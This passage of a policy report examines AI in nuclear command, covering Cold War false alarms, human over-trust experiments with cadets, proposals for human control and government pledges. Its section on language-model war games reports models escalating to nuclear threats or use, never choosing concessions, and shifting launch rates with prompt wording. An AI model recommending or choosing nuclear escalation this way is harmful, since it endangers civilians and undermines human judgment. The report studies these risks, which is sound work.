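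The two countries could also add AI to their existing agreements. Since 1988 they have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every 1 January. They agreed in 2005 to announce missile tests and improve the hotline between their military operations chiefs, and in 2007 to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents. None of these agreements provides for verification, and the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* warns that both sides may become complacent about their obligations. Meegoda wanted new measures to be legally binding because purely political promises had been too easy to evade.

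The accidents agreement could cover a malfunction in automated warning or air defence systems, and the hotline could carry Khan's drone messages. Extending the 1988 agreement to cyberattacks would be harder. Its annual lists work for reactors, whose locations are usually known, but a list of nuclear command networks would show the other side where to attack. Khan therefore suggests only an informal understanding that neither country will use cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command.

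## Evidence on whether human control works

India and Pakistan's promises of human control, and most of the proposals from Washington, Beijing and Rome, assume that a person will notice a false warning or bad advice from a machine. Nobody has watched a leader use AI in a real nuclear crisis, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from Cold War false alarms, experiments in which people took advice from software, and war games between language models.

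### What people knew in 1979, 1980 and 1983

NORAD's false alarm of 9 November 1979, which Lin discussed in Hiroshima, began when a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The warning spread through the American nuclear command network. Kimball (2019) recounts that bomber and missile forces went on alert and an emergency command post known as the "doomsday plane" took off. Tensions with Moscow were low, so there was some scepticism from the start, and the military cancelled the alert because neither satellites nor radars showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

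On 3 June 1980 a failed computer chip caused another false warning. Screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*. Operators became suspicious because a real attack would not look like that, but bomber crews still boarded their aircraft.

Accounts differ on some details of these alarms. In Kimball's version, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, that June night to report 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979 and adds that Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

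On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Stanislav Petrov, an officer at the warning centre near Moscow, correctly judged this to be a false alarm (UPI 2019). He later told interviewers that he didn't expect the United States to start a war with so few missiles. This strategic judgment could have been wrong, since an attack meant only to kill the Soviet leadership might have begun with a few missiles.

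These cases are good evidence that people can catch a machine's mistake when the stakes are real. But they are a biased sample, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to write about it. There were many more false alerts than these three, and the large number of harmless ones makes the human record look better. However, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, said that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency in handling them disturbed him.

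The faults of 1979 and 1980 were also fairly easy to expose, but AI errors tend to be plausible, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). A language model summarising the screens of June 1980 might have written that NORAD was tracking about 200 missiles, which would have hidden the erratic changes in the missile count that made operators suspicious.

People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

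### Why a second sensor helps, and when it doesn't

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the independent sensors mattered in 1979. Suppose one in a million suspicious events is a real attack, and a sensor detects 99.9 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm for 0.01 percent of other events. In 10 billion events there would be 10,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 9,990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be for real attacks.

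If a second sensor of the same quality were added, and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, about 9,980 of the attacks would set off both sensors. The second sensor would repeat only one in 10,000 of the first sensor's false alarms, leaving about 100. When both sensors gave an alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 99 percent.

The gain shrinks if one AI model processes both feeds, because the two sensors' errors are then no longer independent. For example, the model might use the satellite's report to interpret an unclear radar echo, so that a false satellite alarm produced its own confirmation. Here is what happens as the share of repeated false alarms rises, if the system still detects 9,980 attacks:

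| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False double alarms in 10 billion events | Chance that a double alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent sensors) | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 9% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1% |

Even a small overlap in false alarms makes a double alarm much less reliable. If the second feed repeats just one in 100 of the first feed's false alarms, the two may look independent in most tests, but a double alarm is no more likely to be real than false. An officer who sees two confirmations cannot tell which row of the table applies.

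This is one way AI could cause the false confidence that retired general Jack Shanahan warned about in 2025. Kimball also cites Shanahan's article for the view that language models are too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Shanahan's warning is an expert's judgment, since he has no record of AI failures in nuclear command to draw on.

The calculation also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis is so severe that one suspicious event in 10,000 is an attack, an alarm from a single sensor means an attack about half the time, compared with 1 percent in the earlier calculation. In 1979, people who knew that tensions were low could reasonably discount the warning. In a crisis, nobody would know how likely an attack was before the alarm, and a frightened leader could easily overestimate the odds.

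### Cadets and an artificial adviser

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risk of military AI comes from how people use it and sometimes rely on it too much. Researchers have rarely tested this on soldiers, but in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested it on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

The cadets looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same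 task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and members of the public 9 percent. Both figures appear to include rounds when the AI was right. In rounds when it was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups. By either measure, cadets accepted bad advice less than half as often as the public.

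Training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though they acknowledge they can't prove training caused it.

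The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was no more likely to be right when the description was favourable. Because the cadets trusted the description, an army that overstated a tool's testing could lead them to trust a bad one.

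Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, it greatly overstates people's distrust and is weak evidence that training makes people less gullible but no readier to accept good advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have left out many rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

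Two other findings that Kahn and colleagues cite complicate the case for training:

- In an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, over-trust did not fall steadily as people learned more about AI. It was greatest among people who knew a little, so a short course for officers might do more harm than good.
- People make more errors of over-reliance with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. This supports Scharre's worry about software that works well until a crisis.

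The experiment also made human control easier than it would be in a nuclear crisis. In the easy rounds, a cadet who doubted the AI could check the picture against a guide. An officer in a warning centre can't look at the missile and has to rely on other sensors, which may feed the same software. The experiment did not test whether people notice an attack that the software has missed. The cadets were students of about 22, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

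There is less evidence on older officers. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports a survey that asked nearly 100 American officers how far they would trust AI in hypothetical situations. The survey used a convenience sample and did not observe the officers using AI. The experiment on automated threats with British MPs tested how people respond to a rival's machine, so it doesn't fill this gap.

### Language models as leaders and advisers

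If leaders consult language models, their control also depends on what the models recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the King's College London study that Peters cited, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline.

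In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, or a higher one. Some of the higher levels are only threats, so a model that went straight to threatening a strategic nuclear strike would count even if it fired nothing. The 95 percent figure therefore doesn't establish that the rate of actual nuclear use was high, though it may have been. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that Payne called nuclear use "near-universal".

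Payne included random accidents in the simulation that replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model deliberately chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step that an accident escalated to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in about one in six open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Jacquelyn Schneider, who found similar behaviour in older models in 2024, said it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

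There are good reasons not to treat these results as a forecast. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and each game had a winner and a loser. Some prompts included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, which encourages a model to act. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games and could only push them towards war. The online essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects to how Payne designed and interpreted these accidents. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. No people played under the same rules, so nobody knows whether they would have been more restrained. War on the Rocks noted that the paper is more cautious than most of the headlines about it.

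Two studies from August 2026 tested language models, but neither repeated Payne's games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to make the last move in a contest between two fictional countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians and said the leadership expected to win.

Small changes in wording greatly affected some models. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 percent. Someone who asks a model to write out its analysis would probably not expect the request to more than double the chance of a launch.

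*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic questions. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and eight models advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states in each. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. They recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model, but recommended actually using it in less than 2 percent.

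GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to see how much the design matters:

| Study | The model's task | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of many turns | Reached the tactical level or higher in about one in six open-ended games and in every game with a deadline |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a country that can't retaliate | Launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs |
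| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country, choosing from five options | Recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers |

No single rate can describe how often a language model will choose to use nuclear weapons, so a government would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with its own prompts and data.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not discover this. Asking several times is easy, but consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

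The models' advice also varied by country. On average they chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. The study's multiple-choice format left out sensible responses such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of the crisis questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time.

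None of the three studies included a person who could reject the model's advice. Jensen and colleagues want future research on how people and models make decisions together, and want experts' answers to the same scenarios collected for comparison. Without that work, it is hard to say how much a model's tendency to recommend nuclear threats would affect a leader. The West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice, but they could check it by looking at the aircraft again.

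## Where the proposals agree and differ

Even experts who doubt that people will catch a machine's mistakes mostly accept some AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but they disagree about where to set the limits. In the table, "Conditions" means that a proposal allows a use under certain conditions, and "Silent" means that it has no rule for that use.

| Use of AI | Hruby and Miller, 2021 | Saltini's pause, 2023 | Su and colleagues, October 2025 | Five-power framework, 2025 | Rome Declaration, 2026 | Kimball's rules, 2026 | Sisson and Jiang, September 2026 |
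|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | Conditions | Pause | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Silent | Silent |
| Early warning | Conditions | Pause | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Silent |
| Decision support | Conditions | Pause | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Silent | Silent |
| Target planning | Conditions | Pause | Conditions | Silent | Silent | Prohibit | Silent |
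| Launch authority | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Automated retaliation | Prohibit | Prohibit if no person decides | Prohibit if no person decides | Prohibit if no person decides | Prohibit if no person decides | Prohibit if no person decides | Prohibit if no person decides |
| Cyberattack on NC3 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Prohibit | Prohibit | Silent | Conditions |

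Saltini's pause applies only to high-risk models such as large language models. The table uses the broad version of it from her report's summary. At a March 2024 European Leadership Network (ELN) event, she suggested a moratorium for "sensitive" systems, which might not cover message routing. The Strategic Foresight Group and the Future of Life Institute drew up the five-power framework after their roundtables. The launch rule in the last column comes only from Jiang.

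The table has no column for CNA because McDonnell and colleagues assessed risks without saying which uses to permit. It has none for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) because FAS would judge tools by testing them, except in the most sensitive functions.

### What almost everyone accepts

Every proposal in the table except Lowther and McGiffin's American "dead hand" denies AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Peters wants the Pentagon to use more AI in planning but advises against reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

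The proposals agree less about automated retaliation. Hruby and Miller reject even systems like the Soviet Perimeter, which apparently leaves the decision to officers in a bunker. One reason is that the officers might defer to faulty software. The other proposals forbid letting a machine decide by itself, so they arguably do not cover Perimeter.

Most of these experts also doubt that a human in the loop is enough. In the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability*, former ministers and generals warn that using AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could make nuclear use more likely. AI in any of these roles could cause harm before anyone decides whether to launch.

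### Task, model or measured risk

Suppose a military wants a language model to write practice scenarios for missile crews and a simple rules-based program to recommend when to launch. Hruby and Miller judge software mainly by its task, so they would worry far more about the rules-based program. The broad version of Saltini's pause would stop the language model but not the rules-based program. Saltini and Pan would ask how much each program adds to the yearly chance of an accidental launch.

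This is largely a factual disagreement about whether a model's flaws carry over to every task and whether tests can find them. Another factual question is which types of model nuclear forces use. Hruby and Miller cite Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, who expected nuclear forces to rely on rules-based AI because the consequences of a failure would be so severe. If that expectation was right, a pause on language models would require little change from governments. Saltini and two colleagues later thought it highly likely that more advanced AI was already on its way into nuclear forces. Governments could settle this question by disclosing what types of model they use, without revealing how they work.

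Decision support is the hardest case for a rule based on tasks. McDonnell and colleagues write that most of President Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war. The main exception was Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. McDonnell and colleagues suggest training software to generate options for avoiding escalation, so that a future president would hear the case for restraint even if no adviser made it.

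Manpreet Sethi's proposal to forbid AI from drawing up response options would rule out software that leans towards restraint. Hruby and Miller would instead require the software always to include a non-nuclear option. That would keep some of the benefit, though decision-makers might not seriously consider the option. A rival who knew the software leaned towards restraint might also be tempted to push harder, so the argument is partly about deterrence.

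### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

McDonnell and colleagues assumed from the start that nuclear use would most likely grow out of a major conventional war, and SIPRI's researchers share this concern. Few experts dispute the danger. The disagreement is over whether any government would accept limits on its conventional forces, and it comes partly from opposing views of deterrence.

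According to Su and colleagues, Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI on sonar data in December 2023 to help them track Chinese submarines. Such software would protect allied ships in a conventional war, but it might also find the submarines that China relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Beijing would presumably like a limit on it, but an American planner who believes that threatening an enemy's nuclear forces helps deter war would not want one.

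The wording of a ban could determine whether the B-21, a new American bomber that can carry nuclear weapons, may fly autonomously. Hruby and Miller reported that the Pentagon planned to let it do so, but only on non-nuclear missions. Their ban on fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems would probably not affect that plan. The ban that Su and colleagues describe might have to cover every platform able to carry nuclear weapons, in which case the bomber could not fly autonomously even with conventional bombs.

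Countries without nuclear weapons complicate limits on attacks. Su and colleagues think Japan might seek ways to disrupt an adversary's NC3, including by cyberattack, if it came to doubt American protection. The rules that Sisson and Jiang propose for China and the United States would not bind Japan, and a Chinese officer who detected an intrusion might not know which country was responsible.

Su and colleagues also want to keep drones from targeting nuclear infrastructure. Ukraine has used AI-guided drones against Russian bombers and early-warning radars, and it seems unlikely to accept a rule that would require it to spare some of its invader's most valuable weapons.

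### Alone, together or by treaty

Nearly everyone concedes that inspectors could not easily verify limits on software. The proposals differ on what governments might accept anyway. A government could carry out fail-safe reviews and use the European Leadership Network (ELN) checklist without another country's agreement. The ELN's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* suggests that the P5 jointly pledge to keep people involved in critical nuclear decisions, and then work on practical norms. Kimball and the signatories of the Rome Declaration want a treaty.

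Governments could resolve much of this disagreement by choosing an approach suited to each problem. Each can test its own warning software alone, and a joint promise is probably enough to keep people in charge of launches. Limits on submarine-hunting software need a firmer commitment, but they are also among the hardest to verify.

AI might help a little with verification. Hruby and Miller cite a RAND working group that imagined an AI system monitoring a treaty and ruling on violations without human input. Such a system could search satellite images for undeclared missile launchers, but it could not determine what software was running in a command bunker. Governments that refuse to let AI order a launch may not accept its rulings on treaty violations either.

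### Whether nuclear postures must change

Better evidence is least likely to settle the dispute over launch postures, because that dispute is about what deters an attack. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The report warned that AI and better sensors could make American missile submarines easier to find, and recommended adding road-mobile missiles. Kimball argues that every nuclear-armed state already has more than enough weapons for deterrence by its own standards. He could therefore accept the laboratory's warning about submarines and still reject its recommendation.

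McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a weaker state that could not match its rivals' AI might arrange its forces so that commanders under attack had little choice but to use nuclear weapons. That would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. But if its rivals understood the danger, they might behave more cautiously, and the overall risk could fall. Reformers who want slower postures and strategists who want more threatening ones can both cite this argument.

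Su and colleagues think states are holding on to launch on warning more firmly than before, which works against proposals to end it. They quote a retired Chinese missile officer, Yang Chengjun, who wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. They still think the shared danger of launching on a false warning from AI could lead to talks. A promise never to launch on an AI-generated warning alone would be a much smaller concession than giving up launch on warning, but it would reduce the danger less, since a leader could still launch on a false alarm that a second faulty source had confirmed.

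### One warning system under each approach

Suppose an air force builds a system that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data. A neural network assesses whether missiles are coming, and a language model summarizes the result in a one-page briefing for the country's leader.

| Approach | Could the air force use the system? | What would it have to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Hruby and Miller | Yes, once the technology is ready | Make the system understandable and test it continuously, which they thought nobody could yet do in 2021 |
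| Saltini's pause | No, if the models count as high-risk | Merge the data with rules-based software or by hand |
| Saltini and Pan | Yes, if the risk is low enough | Show that the chance of an accidental launch from all causes stays below 1 in 10 million a year |
| FAS | Yes, after testing | Test the software and the officers together, and again before any more sensitive use |
| Su and colleagues | Yes, under human control | Decide which steps are critical, keep people in charge of them and cover AI failures in fail-safe reviews |
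| Kimball | Yes | Leave no physical connection to launch authority, so that a person has to pass on the warning |
| Pugwash's Rome workshop | Yes | Give the leader an independent assessment and time to consider it |
| Sisson and Jiang | Their rules do not cover it | Nothing, but a rival's AI could not attack the system without a person's order |

By 2025 Saltini took a less strict position, because she thought cautious use of AI could improve leaders' awareness of a situation. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network would let the leader challenge the briefing's assumptions and its stated level of confidence. This is sensible but difficult, because if the AI system assigns 90 percent confidence to an attack, nobody can check that figure against a record of real attacks.

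McDonnell and colleagues point out that people can also do harm by distrusting a merged picture that is correct. They also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the ability to gather and analyse the data themselves. Whichever approach it followed, the air force would therefore have to make sure its officers kept practising without the system.

Most of these rules don't specify when the leader should see the warning. Hruby and Miller describe a possible case in which a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts had already seen preparations, and the alert could go out before radar confirms it. The leader would gain time, but the warning might be false.

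Existing practice also varies. According to Hruby and Miller, Russia's system automatically sends a warning to the leadership, while a duty officer can argue through a separate channel that it is mistaken. American analysts check a warning before passing it on, and stop it if they think it is false. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command that defends North America, told Congress he favoured a human on the loop for detecting missiles, because machines are faster. Any of these arrangements could satisfy a promise that only a person may order a launch.

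The most useful single requirement would probably be to send officers the satellite and radar data separately as well as the merged briefing. They could then look for disagreement between the sensors without understanding the neural network. The air force could plant false alarms in exercises and see whether officers caught more of them this way. The extra check would take some of the time that merging the data was meant to save, and it would not meet Saltini's proposal for a pause.

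### Who is missing, and who pays

Israeli and North Korean experts hardly appear in this work. CNA studied only China, Russia and the United States, though its researchers thought many of their findings probably also applied to India, Pakistan and North Korea. Su and colleagues say the West has so far dominated the wider discussion of responsible military AI. Russian experts joined the five-power roundtables, but the organisers' summaries and framework do not show what those experts would accept.

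Governments without nuclear weapons have repeatedly raised the dangers of AI, including in papers for Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings. Some of their officials object in private that a promise of human control could make nuclear use seem legitimate. That objection has had little influence on the experts' proposals, and every one in the table includes such a promise in some form.

The same few sponsors recur. The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for CNA's study, Saltini's 2023 report and work by the Institute for Security and Technology. Germany's foreign ministry paid for much of SIPRI's work. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the five-power roundtables and funded the FAS roundtables. The European Leadership Network and its partners designed the Firebreaks project in response to a call from the Carnegie Corporation of New York for ways to reduce the nuclear risks of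 new technology.

None of this shows that a sponsor dictated a conclusion. Sponsors probably have more influence over the questions, as the State Department had over the questions CNA studied. CNA's recommendations do not mention alert levels, whereas the Rome signatories, who included campaigners and Nobel laureates, asked for lower alert levels and eventual disarmament. A foundation that asks for solutions to technological risks will tend to get proposals about technology, even where a change in doctrine might reduce the risk more.

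Government careers matter too. Hruby had already been confirmed to a senior Energy Department post when her paper came out, and Colin Kahl had run the Pentagon's policy office. People with this experience know what a command system can tolerate and have access to officials, but they may also dismiss ideas that their former colleagues would dislike.

Even unofficial proposals reflect national doctrine. Some Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue favour no-first-use promises, which are already China's policy, while the American members propose procedures that would leave the United States free to use nuclear weapons first.

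## What governments took up

Governments have widely adopted the idea, which experts also proposed, that people should stay in control of nuclear use. Since 2022 they have put versions of it into a working paper, a summit text, a law, a UN resolution and a leaders' statement. It is much harder to show that experts influenced them. In the table below, a "documented" link would mean that a draft, a meeting record or an official's own account shows officials taking the idea from experts. "Plausible" means that experts made the proposal first and had access to the governments concerned. "Resemblance" means that only the content matches.

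| Official text | Closest earlier expert proposal | Link |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American working paper, 2022 | A US commission on AI and Hruby and Miller both suggested such a promise in 2021 | Plausible |
| First version of the US political declaration, February 2023 | The same | Resemblance |
| Seoul summit text, September 2024 | The same | Resemblance |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed on the principle by April | Plausible |
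| US law, 2024 | The 2021 commission's suggestion | Resemblance |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Hruby and Miller wanted nuclear-armed states to declare their AI policies | Resemblance |
| Russian and American treaty reports, 2026 | Saltini suggested in 2023 that such reports cover AI | Resemblance |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had proposed similar arrangements | Plausible |
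| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Sun wanted to extend the promise of human control to other weapons | Resemblance |

None of these links is documented. The American fail-safe review, which Congress ordered in 2021 after former senator Sam Nunn campaigned for one, comes closest. Some of the grades may be too low, because the deniability that makes unofficial talks useful also hides how ideas reach governments. But officials could easily have thought of this principle themselves.

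### One sentence and its copies

In their working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2022 review conference, France, Britain and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues note that the paper also mentions procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Reformers want much the same, but the three governments did not say how much time is sufficient. The United States still keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes.

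The evidence for expert influence is timing and access. The year before the working paper appeared, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Hruby and Miller had each suggested a promise about who may authorise nuclear use, and Hruby was a senior Energy Department official by the time it appeared. However, in a passage that Kimball quotes, the three governments called their promise "consistent with long-standing policy". If that is true, experts did not persuade them to adopt the policy, though they may have persuaded them to publish it. The official wording is also broader than the experts' proposals, because it covers the information that leaders receive as well as authorisation.

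In February 2023 the State Department used almost the same sentence in a political declaration on military AI, released at a conference in The Hague. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* describes the sentence as a central part of the 12-proposal declaration. The revised declaration that the United States opened for other governments to endorse that November no longer included the nuclear clause. The stated reason was that the subject needed "much more discussion", but private objections from officials of states without nuclear weapons also played a part. The removal of this promise may be the best evidence that anyone outside the nuclear-armed governments changed one of these texts.

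The sentence appeared again in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from a summit on military AI in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Su and colleagues note that the nuclear passage repeats the wording of the 2022 working paper, so the table does not count Seoul or the earlier American declaration as separate instances of expert influence. They also note that the blueprint does not specify what "human control and involvement" requires.

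China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the blueprint. It had earlier joined more than 50 other states at The Hague in a vaguer statement that people should remain responsible and accountable for decisions in which militaries use AI. Two months after Seoul, Xi Jinping accepted a promise limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may therefore have disliked the blueprint's broader wording, but it may equally have disliked a process that two American allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, had started.

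Support for the process has since weakened. The summits continued in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, but Kimball says they lack American, Russian and Chinese support. He also says work on the American declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration, which wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

### Biden, Xi and an American law

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is Track II's strongest claim to have influenced a government. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed on the same principle at least seven months earlier, and some members on each side knew the officials responsible.

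The article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* offers another explanation for the agreement, crediting the two governments' only formal AI talks under Biden, in May 2024. Ryan Hass of Brookings called those talks shambolic, but a badly prepared meeting can still establish what each side wants. American officials had also been urging China and Russia to make this promise, so Beijing did not need academics to learn what Washington wanted. The experts may have helped less visibly, by convincing Chinese officials that they would give up little by making the promise. This is plausible, but documenting it would probably require an account from one of those officials.

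That year Congress also passed a law, which Kimball quotes, making it American policy that AI must not weaken the rule of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A "positive" action is presumably one that a person must take before anything happens, such as entering a code. On that reading, Congress wanted a human in the loop, and the law would not be satisfied by a human on the loop who merely watches a machine and fails to object.

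The law is narrower than the 2022 promise in another way. It covers the execution of the president's decisions, but not software that writes his briefing before he decides. Its wording also sounds more like that of nuclear operators than of think tanks, which tend to write about "meaningful human control". The wording is weak evidence about where the principle came from, but there is no stronger evidence connecting the law to the 2021 commission.

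### The General Assembly and the treaty conference

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The resolution dealt specifically with AI in nuclear command, whereas the Seoul blueprint had covered military AI in general. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and oversight of command systems that contain AI, and stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Operationalizing control would be the most demanding part, because a state would have to explain how its control works as well as declare that it exists.

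The Assembly cannot force any state to do this. China, India and Pakistan abstained. India may have feared unequal obligations. China's reason may have been secrecy, but that is a guess based on how little it discloses about its command system. Pakistan's abstention is harder to explain, because it had endorsed the Seoul wording and its defence minister had called at the Security Council that September for stricter rules.

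Four years before the resolution, Hruby and Miller asked nuclear-armed states to declare their policies on AI, but nothing shows that the resolution's sponsors got the idea from them. Kimball, however, wrote that his proposal for regular reports to a standing group of governmental experts builds on a concept in the resolution. The experts behind the five-power framework likewise based their hopes for a joint declaration on statements that governments had already made. Expert and official language may therefore be similar partly because experts borrow from officials.

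Russia and the United States described their policies in national reports to the treaty's review conference in the spring of 2026. Russia called human involvement and judgment in nuclear matters an "immutable constant" and referred to strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders, which was more than it had said before. But Russia presented its statement as a description of existing practice, as the United States and its allies did with their working paper, so neither document required any change.

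In its report, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Its earlier wording had covered only actions "critical" to those tasks. If the drafters deliberately omitted "critical", a person would now have to be involved in every step that informs the president, including the routine sorting of sensor data that software already does. They probably just shortened the sentence. The Pentagon could settle this by explaining the change, which would also begin to provide the operational detail that the Assembly had requested.

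Both reports did roughly what Saltini had suggested to the five recognised nuclear powers in 2023, though she had wanted the states to describe how they planned to manage AI risks, not just repeat a principle. The General Assembly's request, made only months earlier, may also have prompted the reports. The conference ended in May without consensus, but national reports don't require it.

That autumn India told a UN disarmament debate that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Two committee votes showed how separate UN debates on nuclear weapons and on AI can be. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that 150 countries supported Japan's annual call for nuclear abolition in October. Seven voted against it, including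 China and Russia, and 25 abstained, including the United States and France. In November another committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. The draft covers only non-military uses, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Neither text is a successor to resolution 80/23.

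### American and Chinese officials in 2026

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart official AI talks. The Chinese announcement did not specify what the talks would cover. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, which is a different problem from AI in nuclear command.

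Chinese experts published broader agendas around the time of the visit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to discuss AI-related red lines in nuclear command, among other subjects. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and suggested narrower steps, including a way to communicate about AI incidents.

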